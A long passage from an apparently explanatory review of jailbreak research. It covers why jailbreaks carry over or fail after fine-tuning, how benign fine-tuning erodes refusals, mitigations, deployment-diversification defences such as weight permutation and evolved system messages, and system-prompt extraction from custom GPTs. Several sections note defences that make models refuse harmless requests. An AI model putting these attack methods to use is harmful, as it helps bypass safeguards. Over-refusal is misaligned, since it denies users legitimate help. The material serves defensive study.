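| GCG | 43 | 17.2 | 40 |

TUJA worked on more than twice as many requests as GCG on the base model, yet fine-tuning disabled the same share of each attack's jailbreaks. TUJA, DSN, Guiding-GCG and IRIS are all refinements of GCG, and the team ran them with the same suffix length and search settings. On this model, the type of search seems to have mattered more to whether jailbreaks survived fine-tuning than how often the attack worked. The pattern is less clear on other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, 72% of TUJA's jailbreaks still worked after fine-tuning, the same share as AutoDAN's.

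An attack could succeed on nearly every request while pushing each one only just past the boundary, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that each jailbreak is strong. Tan and colleagues recorded whether each prompt worked, not how strongly, so their results don't show whether the stronger jailbreaks were the ones that survived.

Another explanation is overfitting, in which a search produces text that works only because of accidental details of one model's weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of an input influenced a model's assessment of the user's intent by removing the parts one at a time and recording how the model's prediction changed. In their worked example, a suffix that GCG found on Llama-2-7B accounted for 63% of the influence on that model, leaving little for the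 harmful words. On Llama-2-13B, the same suffix accounted for only 35%, and the harmful words regained some of their influence.

The suffix was also fragile on Llama-2-7B, the model it came from. When Lin and colleagues swapped the suffix's two halves, its share of the influence fell from 63% to 40%. Ordinary-language text generated by PAIR also lost influence on the larger model, where its share fell from 67% to 43%, so overfitting may not be limited to meaningless strings.

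One example can't show how common this is, and Llama-2-13B is not a customised version of Llama-2-7B. But overfitting would explain why so many jailbreaks from GCG and its refinements failed to carry over on DeepSeek-7B. Overfitting is also compatible with a refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, customisation would shrink the jailbreak's shift instead of moving the starting point.

Overfitting explains the LAA results less well, since LAA's search usually found the same text with or without a persona in place.

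### Shared behaviour or shared geometry

Jailbreaks might also transfer because models respond to text in similar ways, whatever their hidden states look like. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible in a simple case. One network turns an input *x* into a hidden state φ(*x*) and computes the output *w* · φ(*x*). A second network has the hidden state *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the output weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ cancel out, so the networks give the same output for every input. Any attack that changes only the input therefore works equally well on both.

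An attack that instead adds a change δ directly to the hidden state alters the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ, which usually differ. If *Q* is a random rotation and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the effect of the best such attack on the first network averages about 1.2% of its original size on the second, and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

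Experiments on language models gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", which are numbers fed into a model in place of words, and found that these rarely worked on other models unless the models' representations were closely aligned. Text suffixes transferred much better. The team optimised them on two image-reading models at a time and tested them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0% to 100%. The suffixes showed signs of transferring better between models built on the same language model.

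The similarity score that Angell and colleagues used can't fully separate the two explanations. Rotating all of a model's hidden states would not change the score, so two models can score as very similar even if their refusal directions differ.

Customised deployments inherit their base model's behaviour and the geometry of its internal representations. A new system prompt does not change that geometry, and light fine-tuning probably preserves most of it.

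The distinction matters more for attacks that use images. A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that images act like direct changes to the hidden state. Text reaches a model through a shared vocabulary, while an image passes through a projector specific to that model. This could explain why ordinary adversarial images stopped working on Qwen2-VL after fine-tuning changed the image encoder, which supplies the projector's input. However, fine-tuning the projector along with the language model had little more effect than fine-tuning the language model alone.

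## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning may break an old jailbreak, but it can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests that contain no trick, so an attacker may no longer need a jailbreak. This can happen even with *benign fine-tuning*, in which the data has no harmful content and the operator does not intend to weaken safety.

Papers on this subject often call a fine-tuned model "jailbroken" if it answers plain harmful requests, and call the share of those requests it answers the "attack success rate". That share is called the *compliance rate* below to avoid confusion with real jailbreaks.

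### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. After one pass through the data, compliance with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, measured by keyword matching, rose from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 5.2% for Llama 2. The team had first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca, so little in the training data reinforced refusals. Fine-tuning on data that includes some refusals might weaken a model's safety less.

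The measured loss of safety depended heavily on the test. The team also wrote 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. When a keyword judge scored the same GPT-3.5 answers, the rise was from 11.2% to 44.6%, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged almost nothing before or after fine-tuning.

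Training settings also mattered. The same Alpaca data raised Llama 2's rate to 46.4% instead of 16.1% when training used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which make larger and more frequent changes to the weights.

The paper's largest increases came from data designed to do damage, so they don't show what happens to an ordinary operator. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing harmful but trained the model to take on an obedient new identity, and these raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%.

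### How much newer models lose

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two newer open models on random samples of Alpaca and tested them on HEx-PHI, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests the models complied with.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
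| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset, each used five times, undid most of its refusals. Dolly, a similar dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, had much the same effect. Even a version of Llama given extra safety training on 10,000 additional refusals went from complying with none of the requests to complying with 59.6% after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples.

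However, full fine-tuning with these settings damaged Llama in other ways. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. No operator would knowingly release the model trained on 5,000 examples. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after 5,000 examples, so an operator might actually use that version. Its 44.8% compliance rate is therefore the more realistic warning.

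LoRA does not reliably protect refusals, though. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with LoRA, its compliance rate was 25.2%, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning. They used a higher learning rate and smaller batches for LoRA, which may explain the difference.

### Fine-tunes that changed little

Some fine-tuned models keep nearly all their refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three open models on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. A judge graded the models' answers to AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average scores were between 1.00 and 1.13. On two other benchmarks they were 1.1 to 1.7, which the team describes as close to where the models started.

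Fine-tuning on specialist data can also weaken refusals only slightly. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2026), Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on six datasets and attacked each version with three automatic jailbreak searches. The average success rate was 18.8% on the original model, 20.0% after training on engineering questions, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after legal or cybersecurity texts. Training on two harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. The rates for individual attacks move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests that each attack was tested on 80 requests. If so, the largest rise for any single attack after harmless training was about four more successful requests.

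In one case, fine-tuning made the model safer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it then answered fewer harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, because they found a reference to a safety evaluation in the training log. If so, the improvement came from those safeguards, and an operator fine-tuning an open-weight model on the same data would not get it.

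These studies used different models, benchmarks and training settings, so their results are hard to compare. But Guo and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of data and got compliance rates of 75.4% and 2.4% by changing only the training method and its settings. The training procedure evidently matters a great deal, even when the data is harmless.

### How unstable the scores are

Small, chance differences in training can also change the result. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal amounts of Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including a further experiment, this gave them 150 versions, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

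In the most extreme case, the compliance rate after four passes through Dolly was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference came from random sampling, because the team generated answers at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model generally varied more than repeated tests of the original.

The study is better evidence about instability than about how much fine-tuning reduces safety. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they cite download pages for the versions without that training. If they used those versions, the models had few trained refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

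Findings also differ on whether longer training weakens refusals further. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate was 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca and 23.0% after five. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, the rates rose or stayed level with further passes.

A change of one to three points, like those Pandey and colleagues found with harmless data, could easily disappear with another random seed. The rise from 6.2% to 75.4%, averaged over two seeds, is far too large for seed variation to explain.

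### Which training data does the damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an experiment that sorted Alpaca into 20 groups of similar examples. Training Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 examples from a group made up mostly of requests for lists raised the model's harmfulness score from 0% to 56.3%. Training it on 100 examples that an earlier method had picked for their resemblance to harmful data raised the score to only 40.7%. A uniform dataset may therefore be riskier than a varied one, which matters for operators who train a model to give one kind of answer.

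Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to predict the damage from each example. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety data, and recorded how the weights changed in each. For a new example *z*, they calculated how a single training step would change the weights, then compared this with the two recorded changes. Adding up the results over the trained parts *m* of the model gives the risk score

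risk(*z*) = Σ [*u*ₘ(*z*) · *d*ₘ − *u*ₘ(*z*) · *s*ₘ],

where *u*ₘ(*z*) is the direction of the example's change in part *m*, *d*ₘ is the direction from harmful training and *s*ₘ is the direction from safety training. The score is high if learning from the example moves the weights in much the same way as learning from harmful answers.

To test the score, the team divided Dolly examples into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, and trained Qwen3-8B on each group separately. The compliance rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, though the riskiest group raised the larger model's compliance rate to only 28.9%. Compliance fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 tests across three models and two datasets. With four earlier scoring methods, this happened in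 only one of 24 tests. The group that one of these methods rated riskiest produced a compliance rate of 9.6%, while its middle group produced 52.2%.

Simple features of a dataset are less reliable guides. Pandey and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded more often after training on data with toxic text, or with answers that were longer or used a less varied vocabulary. The correlations were about 0.7 in magnitude. But the study had only six datasets, and its reported significance levels match 18 observations, which suggests the team counted each dataset once for each of the three attacks. Two of the six were deliberately harmful and produced by far the highest jailbreak rates, so the correlations may mostly reflect how those two differ from the rest.

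Harmless training data that the model initially refuses is another warning sign. Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote harmless instructions so that the model tended to mistake them for dangerous ones, then trained it to give the original, harmless answers. The model at first refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in four matched datasets. After training, its average harmfulness grade on AdvBench was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the unmodified instructions. Training the model not to refuse these instructions also made it refuse real harmful requests less often.

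This happened only when the model could not learn a narrow exception. In one comparison, the model initially refused more than 90% of the instructions in both datasets. In one dataset, a simple surface cue marked the suspicious instructions. The model could learn to ignore that cue, and after training it complied with only 5% of AdvBench requests. After training on the other dataset, which had no such cue, it complied with 69%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is far larger than the differences between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found.

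An operator could cause the same problem by accident. For example, a pharmacy's training data might contain many legitimate questions about overdoses that the base model tends to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues' results suggest that training the model to answer them could weaken its other refusals, although they did not test this kind of data.

Fraser and colleagues tried the opposite, training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did much less damage than training on the datasets' original answers, since a model that already gives the answers in its training data has little to change. With Dolly, the model even became slightly safer after the first pass.

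### Four explanations and where they conflict

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as found in earlier work that Wang, Zhang and colleagues summarise. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so an opening such as an apology or "Sure" usually determines whether the rest of the answer refuses or helps. Safety training can therefore work by changing little more than the opening, and fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers can undo that change.

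An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and then gives harmful help anyway in 1% of those answers. When it opens helpfully, it gives harmful help 90% of the time. The compliance rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 ≈ 3%.

If fine-tuning cuts the share of refusing openings to 40% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes

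0.40 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 54%.

Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by making fine-tuned models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the version of Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, which fits the explanation. In the version with only 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. Because that model still sometimes gave harmful help after apologising, its weakness wasn't confined to its opening words.

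A second explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and the operator's data as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the second task only, so if some of those weights also support refusals, nothing in the procedure prevents the refusals from getting worse.

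Measurements by Wang, Zhang and colleagues partly fit this account. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the direction associated with harmful training. Safety fell only slightly at first and then collapsed, as if the weights could change only a limited amount before safety failed. However, the team found the harmful direction using supervised training on example answers and the safe direction using preference training, so some of the movement may reflect supervised training in general rather than harmful training in particular.

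Fine-tuned models recover their refusals quickly, which is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't erase what they learned in safety training. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples restored refusal of every test request after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. A model that had to relearn refusal from scratch would presumably need more.

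Their own explanation is a failure of *routing*, meaning that the model still detects harmful requests but this no longer leads it to refuse. To look for this failure, they converted the hidden states at each layer into predictions of the next word. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for a refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for a helpful opening grew earlier and ended up stronger.

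They also found that the model's refusals had become more sensitive to small changes in the last layer's weights. By their measure, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions, which could explain why a little training damages safety more than knowledge.

The team's causal test is weaker than it appears. Replacing the fine-tuned model's last-layer hidden state with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance signals. But a model computes its next word almost directly from that hidden state, so the replacement would have this effect whichever layers fine-tuning had damaged. Replacing the hidden states at earlier layers restored less of the difference. This result is more useful because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers pushed it back towards complying.

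The routing explanation is compatible with the first-token explanation, since a disturbed route would show up first in the answer's opening words. It is also compatible with a refusal direction, because fine-tuning could preserve the information along that direction while weakening its effect on the answer.

The fourth explanation is overlap between the operator's data and the data used in safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, researchers gave a version of Llama 2 without safety training safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later task. Refusals learned from similar examples were less durable, with harmfulness up to 10.33% higher after training on the later task. The researchers suggest that similar examples teach the model to refuse only within a narrow range of inputs, and that the later training overwrites those refusals.

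Overlap might also explain the damage from harmless instructions that the model initially refuses, because these instructions resemble the requests it learned to refuse in safety training. But one of the two experiments compared hidden states across datasets, while the other measured how readily the model refused.

Guo and colleagues dispute the related explanation that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals because a few unusual examples change the weights in the same way as harmful data. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful data. Its compliance with harmful requests still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Avoiding examples that resemble harmful data in their effect on the weights therefore reduced the loss of refusals but did not prevent it.

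Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because the same Llama model had a compliance rate of only 0.4% after training on their safest 1,000 Alpaca examples. They used a different risk score and trained with LoRA, whereas Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning. Careful selection may work with either training method, or only with lighter training such as LoRA. Testing both selections with both methods would help settle this.

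More than one explanation may be right. Guo and colleagues suggest that routing fails early and forgetting becomes important later. Their evidence is that Llama lost much more general knowledge after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples than on 100.

### What mitigation preserves

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the operator's data. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca before training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. This lowered the compliance rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples instead of 250 brought no further improvement.

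That seems hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' complete recovery from ten examples, but they used different models and trained on the safety examples after the fine-tuning, not during it. They also measured success by compliance with harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests too would look fully repaired. Their other tests, mostly multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, might not reveal this problem. A proper test would also count refusals of harmless requests, as it would for system prompts that make a model refuse more of everything.

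Alssum and colleagues compared several methods designed to prevent forgetting. Some discourage changes to the weights that matter most for refusals. Others store safety examples and use them again during fine-tuning, and one merges the weights of separately trained versions afterwards. The best was Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores harmful prompts along with the safe model's output scores, the numbers from which it calculates the probability of each next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

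task loss + λ × average squared difference between current and stored scores.

A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the old behaviour. Storing the scores for a refusal as well as its text records how strongly the safe model preferred to refuse. According to Alssum and colleagues, DER reduced compliance more than the other methods without hurting performance on the operator's task. They tested it on mathematics, sentiment classification and programming with three small model families, and it also helped when the operator's data contained some harmful examples.

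A company that runs a fine-tuning service could apply DER to every customer's job, because it has the safe model and its own safety data. An operator using an open-weight model also has the safe model, but would need to collect the harmful prompts. Operators can also train more gently or remove the riskiest examples, although calculating the risk score requires access to the weights.

These remedies mostly protect a model's refusals of plain harmful requests, and a model that refuses those can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. For example, adding refusals to the fine-tuning data only modestly reduced the success of PGP, an attack by Tan and colleagues.

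### How a broken jailbreak can hide a weaker model

Fine-tuning can therefore stop an old jailbreak from working and still leave the model less safe. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 harmful requests a model answers, with and without a jailbreak found on the base model.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 | 30 |
| Request with the old jailbreak | 60 | 24 |
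| Answered in at least one of the two forms | 60 | 42 |

After fine-tuning, someone with no jailbreak can get 30 answers instead of two, which is more than the 24 that the old jailbreak now gets. A researcher who tested only the old jailbreak would miss this. They would see its successes fall from 60 to 24 and might conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer. If 18 of the original 60 successes remain, the retained share is 30%, which would also look like good support for the hypothesis that customisation is a defence.

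An attacker who tries both forms gets 42 answers, still fewer than before. But the attacker can also try other jailbreaks. A model that already answers 30 plain requests may need only a slight push to answer many of the others, so a weaker attack that failed on the base model could now succeed. The table can't show this because it includes only one jailbreak.

Fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states so that harmful requests fall closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, which makes the model less safe. The same fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of one particular jailbreak enough that it stops working.

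Something similar happened in the experiment with adversarial images described earlier. After Qwen2-VL was fine-tuned on general examples, the measured success of ordinary images against it fell sharply. But the model also failed to refuse 45% of the harmful requests when no attack was used, so the lower success rate does not show that the model had become safer.

However, fine-tuning can stop a jailbreak from working without weakening the model's refusals. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, it stopped roughly half of the old GCG jailbreaks, but the models weren't noticeably more likely to comply with plain harmful requests, or noticeably better at resisting new searches for jailbreaks.

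That study is the most complete because it measured plain requests, old jailbreaks and new ones on the same fine-tuned models. Pandey and colleagues also compared plain requests with jailbreaks, using an existing public collection, and concluded that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the type of attack. But they did not measure how many of the jailbreaks that worked on the original model still worked after fine-tuning.

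Most of the other experiments on benign fine-tuning, including those by Guo and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues, used only requests without a jailbreak. Their results show whether a fine-tuned model refuses less often, but not whether a jailbreak that worked before fine-tuning would still work.

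## Making each deployment different on purpose

Operators customise a model to make a better product, so any protection this gives against jailbreaks is accidental, and the same changes can weaken refusals. A defender could instead choose the differences for security, as makers of ordinary software sometimes do. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes software diversification, in which a developer ships many variants of a program that do the same job but differ in details such as how they arrange memory. An attack tuned to one variant then fails on the others.

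A security change can also help without making deployments differ. If a system prompt makes a model much harder to jailbreak, every operator can use the same one. The first two designs below mostly aim to make each deployment harder to jailbreak in this way, and only the third depends on the deployment being different from others.

### System messages bred for resistance

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* compares existing system messages and also searches for better ones with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best.

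The researchers began with the long safety message from their main experiment and had GPT-3.5 write 20 variations on it. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 more. The researchers then tested all 40 messages against 200 jailbreaks that had worked against the original long message, and kept the 20 that blocked the most. They compared three ways to produce new messages: rephrasing an existing one, combining two, and combining two and then rephrasing the result.

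The table shows the percentage of 600 other jailbreaks that worked against the best message from each method. These jailbreaks were found under the short message or no message.

| Model | Original long message | Rephrasing | Combining | Combining, then rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 44.8 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
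| Vicuna-7b | 83.5 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna-13b | 95.3 | 44.5 | 36.7 | 89.2 |

Combining messages stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on the three stronger models. Rephrasing did much less, and on Llama-2-7b-chat the best rephrased message worked less well than the original. The researchers suggest that combining works better because the combined messages can differ more in meaning from the original. Vicuna remained easy to jailbreak whatever the message.

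These scores are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best messages using the same jailbreaks that the table counts. More seriously, the algorithm rewards any message that stops jailbreaks, even one that makes the model refuse almost everything. The researchers report no test of whether the model still answered ordinary requests under the new messages, so a score of zero on Llama-2-13b-chat could mean that the model resists jailbreaks very well or that it refuses most ordinary requests too.

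The experiments also didn't include a search for new jailbreaks under the evolved messages. The search tool had already found 300 working jailbreaks under the original long message on every model, including Llama-2-7b-chat, where that message stopped about 90% of the jailbreaks found under the other two messages. Evidently, how well a message resists old jailbreaks is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can find new ones.

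Each run of the algorithm ends with 20 messages, so a provider could give different operators different ones. The team didn't test whether a jailbreak that works against one evolved message also works against the others, so it's unknown whether this would keep a jailbreak from spreading. The messages all evolved from the same paragraph, so they may well share weaknesses.

### Reusing a defence on similar deployments

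Evolving a separate message for every deployment takes a lot of testing. Helm and colleagues asked whether a defence chosen for one deployment would work on others that behave similarly. Their defence places one example of a model refusing a harmful request before the user's message. They collected 220 such examples from existing model answers, tried them all on selected models or configurations, and chose for each the example that left the lowest attack success rate.

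The researchers gave each new deployment the defence they had chosen for the previously tested deployment with the most similar answers. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far apart the two deployments' sets of answers were.

Matching by similarity helped a little when the deployments were different models. Across 51 models, it cut attack success more than using the defence of a randomly chosen tested model did, by 3.8 percentage points with the keyword judge and 1.4 points with a language model as judge. Using only three tested models gave nearly all the benefit of using 23.

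Across different system prompts on one model, Gemma 3 4B, the advantage over random matching shrank to one percentage point. This seems to be because one example was chosen for 10 of the 21 configurations on which the team selected a defence, and it worked well on most of the others. The chosen defences beat randomly drawn refusal examples on 91% of the configurations, so selection was worth doing, but doing it separately for each system prompt added very little.

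This helps an operator who wants a low-effort defence, but it makes diversification harder. If each operator independently picks the example that tests best, many will pick the same one, and an attacker who learns to get past it will find all of their deployments easier to attack. Deployments will differ only if somebody deliberately accepts defences that test slightly worse.

Models with the defence also refused many more harmless requests. On the models for which Helm and colleagues optimised it, compliance with 100 harmless requests fell from 73% to 41% by the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% by the language-model judge. On attacks that the team had not used to choose the defence, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones. The example seems to have made these models refuse more of everything, as many safety-oriented system prompts do. An operator whose assistant refused that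 many harmless requests would probably remove the defence.

### A secret change to the weights

Tan and colleagues designed a defence, PGP-Guard, that is much closer to software diversification. The operator rearranges an open-weight model's weights according to a secret key, which leaves its answers unchanged, and then fine-tunes it as usual. An attacker who knows the base model can search for a jailbreak only on the public weights.

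The defence makes two kinds of change. The first reorders the hidden units in a part of each layer called the MLP. Each unit does a small calculation, and the layer adds up the results, so their order doesn't affect the total. If *W*₁ and *b*₁ hold the weights going into the units, *W*₂ holds the weights coming out and *P* is a reordering, the new weights are

*W*₁′ = *PW*₁, *b*₁′ = *Pb*₁ and *W*₂′ = *W*₂*P*ᵀ.

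The second change rescales the attention part of each layer, which determines how words in the text influence one another. Attention multiplies one table of numbers, *Q*, by another, *K*. If the defence multiplies the columns of *Q* by secret factors *A* and divides those of *K* by the same factors, the product stays the same:

(*QA*)(*KA*⁻¹)ᵀ = *QKᵀ*.

It treats another pair of tables in the same way. The secret key consists of all the reorderings and factors.

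On the four base models in the main comparison, the team's own attack, PGP, worked on both the base model and its ordinary fine-tuned versions for 67% to 89% of requests. PGP-Guard cut that to between 18% and 31%, and results on the other four base models were similar. The next best defence the team tried, which retrains the model's internal activity to disrupt harmful answers, left PGP working on 48% to 67% of requests across all eight.

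PGP-Guard seems to reduce the product's performance only slightly, unlike the refusal examples. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on maths problems was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of answers containing valid code fell by three to four percentage points on two programming datasets.

### Where the resistance could come from

It is unclear why this defence works. By design, the rearranged model gives the same output as the public model for every input, so the same jailbreaks work on both before fine-tuning. Any resistance must therefore arise during fine-tuning.

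The defence's two changes affect only the arithmetic inside each layer, where they cancel out. The hidden states passed from one layer to the next stay the same, and PGP uses those to choose its prompts. This conflicts with Tan and colleagues' explanation that the rearranged model avoids the inherited weakness because it represents text differently from the public one.

The reordering should make no difference during fine-tuning either. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step against the gradient *G*, which records how much each weight contributes to the error. With learning rate η, one step turns *W*₁ into *W*₁ − η*G*. Reordering the units reorders their gradients in the same way, so the rearranged model's step gives

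*PW*₁ − η*PG* = *P*(*W*₁ − η*G*).

The right-hand side is the reordered version of what the public model would have become. The same is true after every later step, so with the same data and settings, fine-tuning produces the same model with its weights reordered. This also holds for Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the size of each step, because it treats each weight separately. Tiny rounding differences could accumulate, but they would protect the model no more than a different random seed would.

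Rescaling is different. Suppose the defence stores a weight *w* as *aw*. Its gradient *g* becomes *g*/*a*, and one step gives

*aw* − η*g*/*a* = *a*(*w* − η*g*/*a*²).

The weight now learns as if its learning rate were *a*² times smaller, while its partner, which the defence divided by *a*, learns as if its rate were *a*² times larger. If *a* is 4, that factor is 16. With Adam the factor is closer to *a* than to *a*², but fine-tuning still follows a different path and can produce a model that behaves differently. If the defence works as described, nearly all of its effect must come from the rescaling.

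The experiments don't show whether that explanation is right, because Tan and colleagues always applied the two changes together. Another of their results counts against it, because PGP's success hardly changed when they varied the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B. But that result doesn't rule the explanation out, since changing the learning rate for the whole model is a milder disturbance than speeding up some weights and slowing down others.

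The rescaling may also have altered the model before fine-tuning began. Llama 2 and many other models rotate the numbers in *Q* and *K*, two at a time, to record each word's position. With this rotation, the secret factors cancel only if both numbers in a pair have the same factor. The paper's formulas leave out the rotation. If the team's software did too, the rearranged model was not quite equivalent to the public one, and some jailbreaks may have failed because of that difference.

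Some simple tests would settle most of this. Running PGP on the rearranged model before fine-tuning would show whether it is equivalent to the original. If it is, PGP's success rate on Llama-2-7B should still be 87%. Fine-tuning one copy with only the reordering and another with only the rescaling would show which change matters. A third test is to search for new jailbreaks directly on the protected models. If the search succeeded as often as it does on ordinary fine-tuned models, the protected models would be different but no harder to jailbreak, which is all diversification is meant to achieve.

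The fall in PGP's success is too large and too consistent across eight base models to be sampling noise. But Tan and colleagues tested the defence only against PGP, and nobody has yet shown why it works, so it is too early to assume it would stop other attacks.

### Guessing the key

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to imitate it. Tan and colleagues tested this by picking a key at random, applying it to the public model and fine-tuning the result as a stand-in for the target. They ran ten trials on each of three base models and recorded the best result for each of the five fine-tuning datasets. These best results averaged 29.9%. Each trial took about 12 hours on one GPU.

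PGP without guessing averaged about 25% against the protected versions of the same three models. The best of ten tries will usually beat an average by luck alone, so guessing may not have helped the attacker.

The test also provides some evidence that giving every operator a different key would limit the spread of jailbreaks, although the team didn't set out to measure this. The attacker's stand-in was in effect another operator's deployment, with its own key and its own fine-tuning, and jailbreaks prepared using it rarely worked on the target.

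A random guess is a weak attack, however. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the protected weights could work out an approximate key, and they rely on the operator to keep those weights private. They also assume that the attacker can't query the deployment, but an attacker who can may not need the key. Queries raised PGP's success by about ten points on ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, and the team didn't repeat that test with the defence in place.

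Attackers may also be able to restore an attack that has stopped working. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that attackers can adapt attacks to a fine-tuned model by using related versions of it.

### How long a system prompt stays secret

A defence that depends on an unusual system prompt is easier to copy, because an attacker can get the model to repeat the prompt. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tried to extract the instructions of 216 custom GPTs, with up to three attempts on each, and succeeded on 210 (97.2%). None of the other six had the code interpreter, which lets the assistant run programs.

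Later studies have found much the same. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested 10,000 custom GPTs and extracted instructions from 98.8%. The most basic attacks still worked on 77.5% of those whose builders had added instructions against leaking. Longer defensive instructions worked better, especially those with examples of suspicious requests and set replies.

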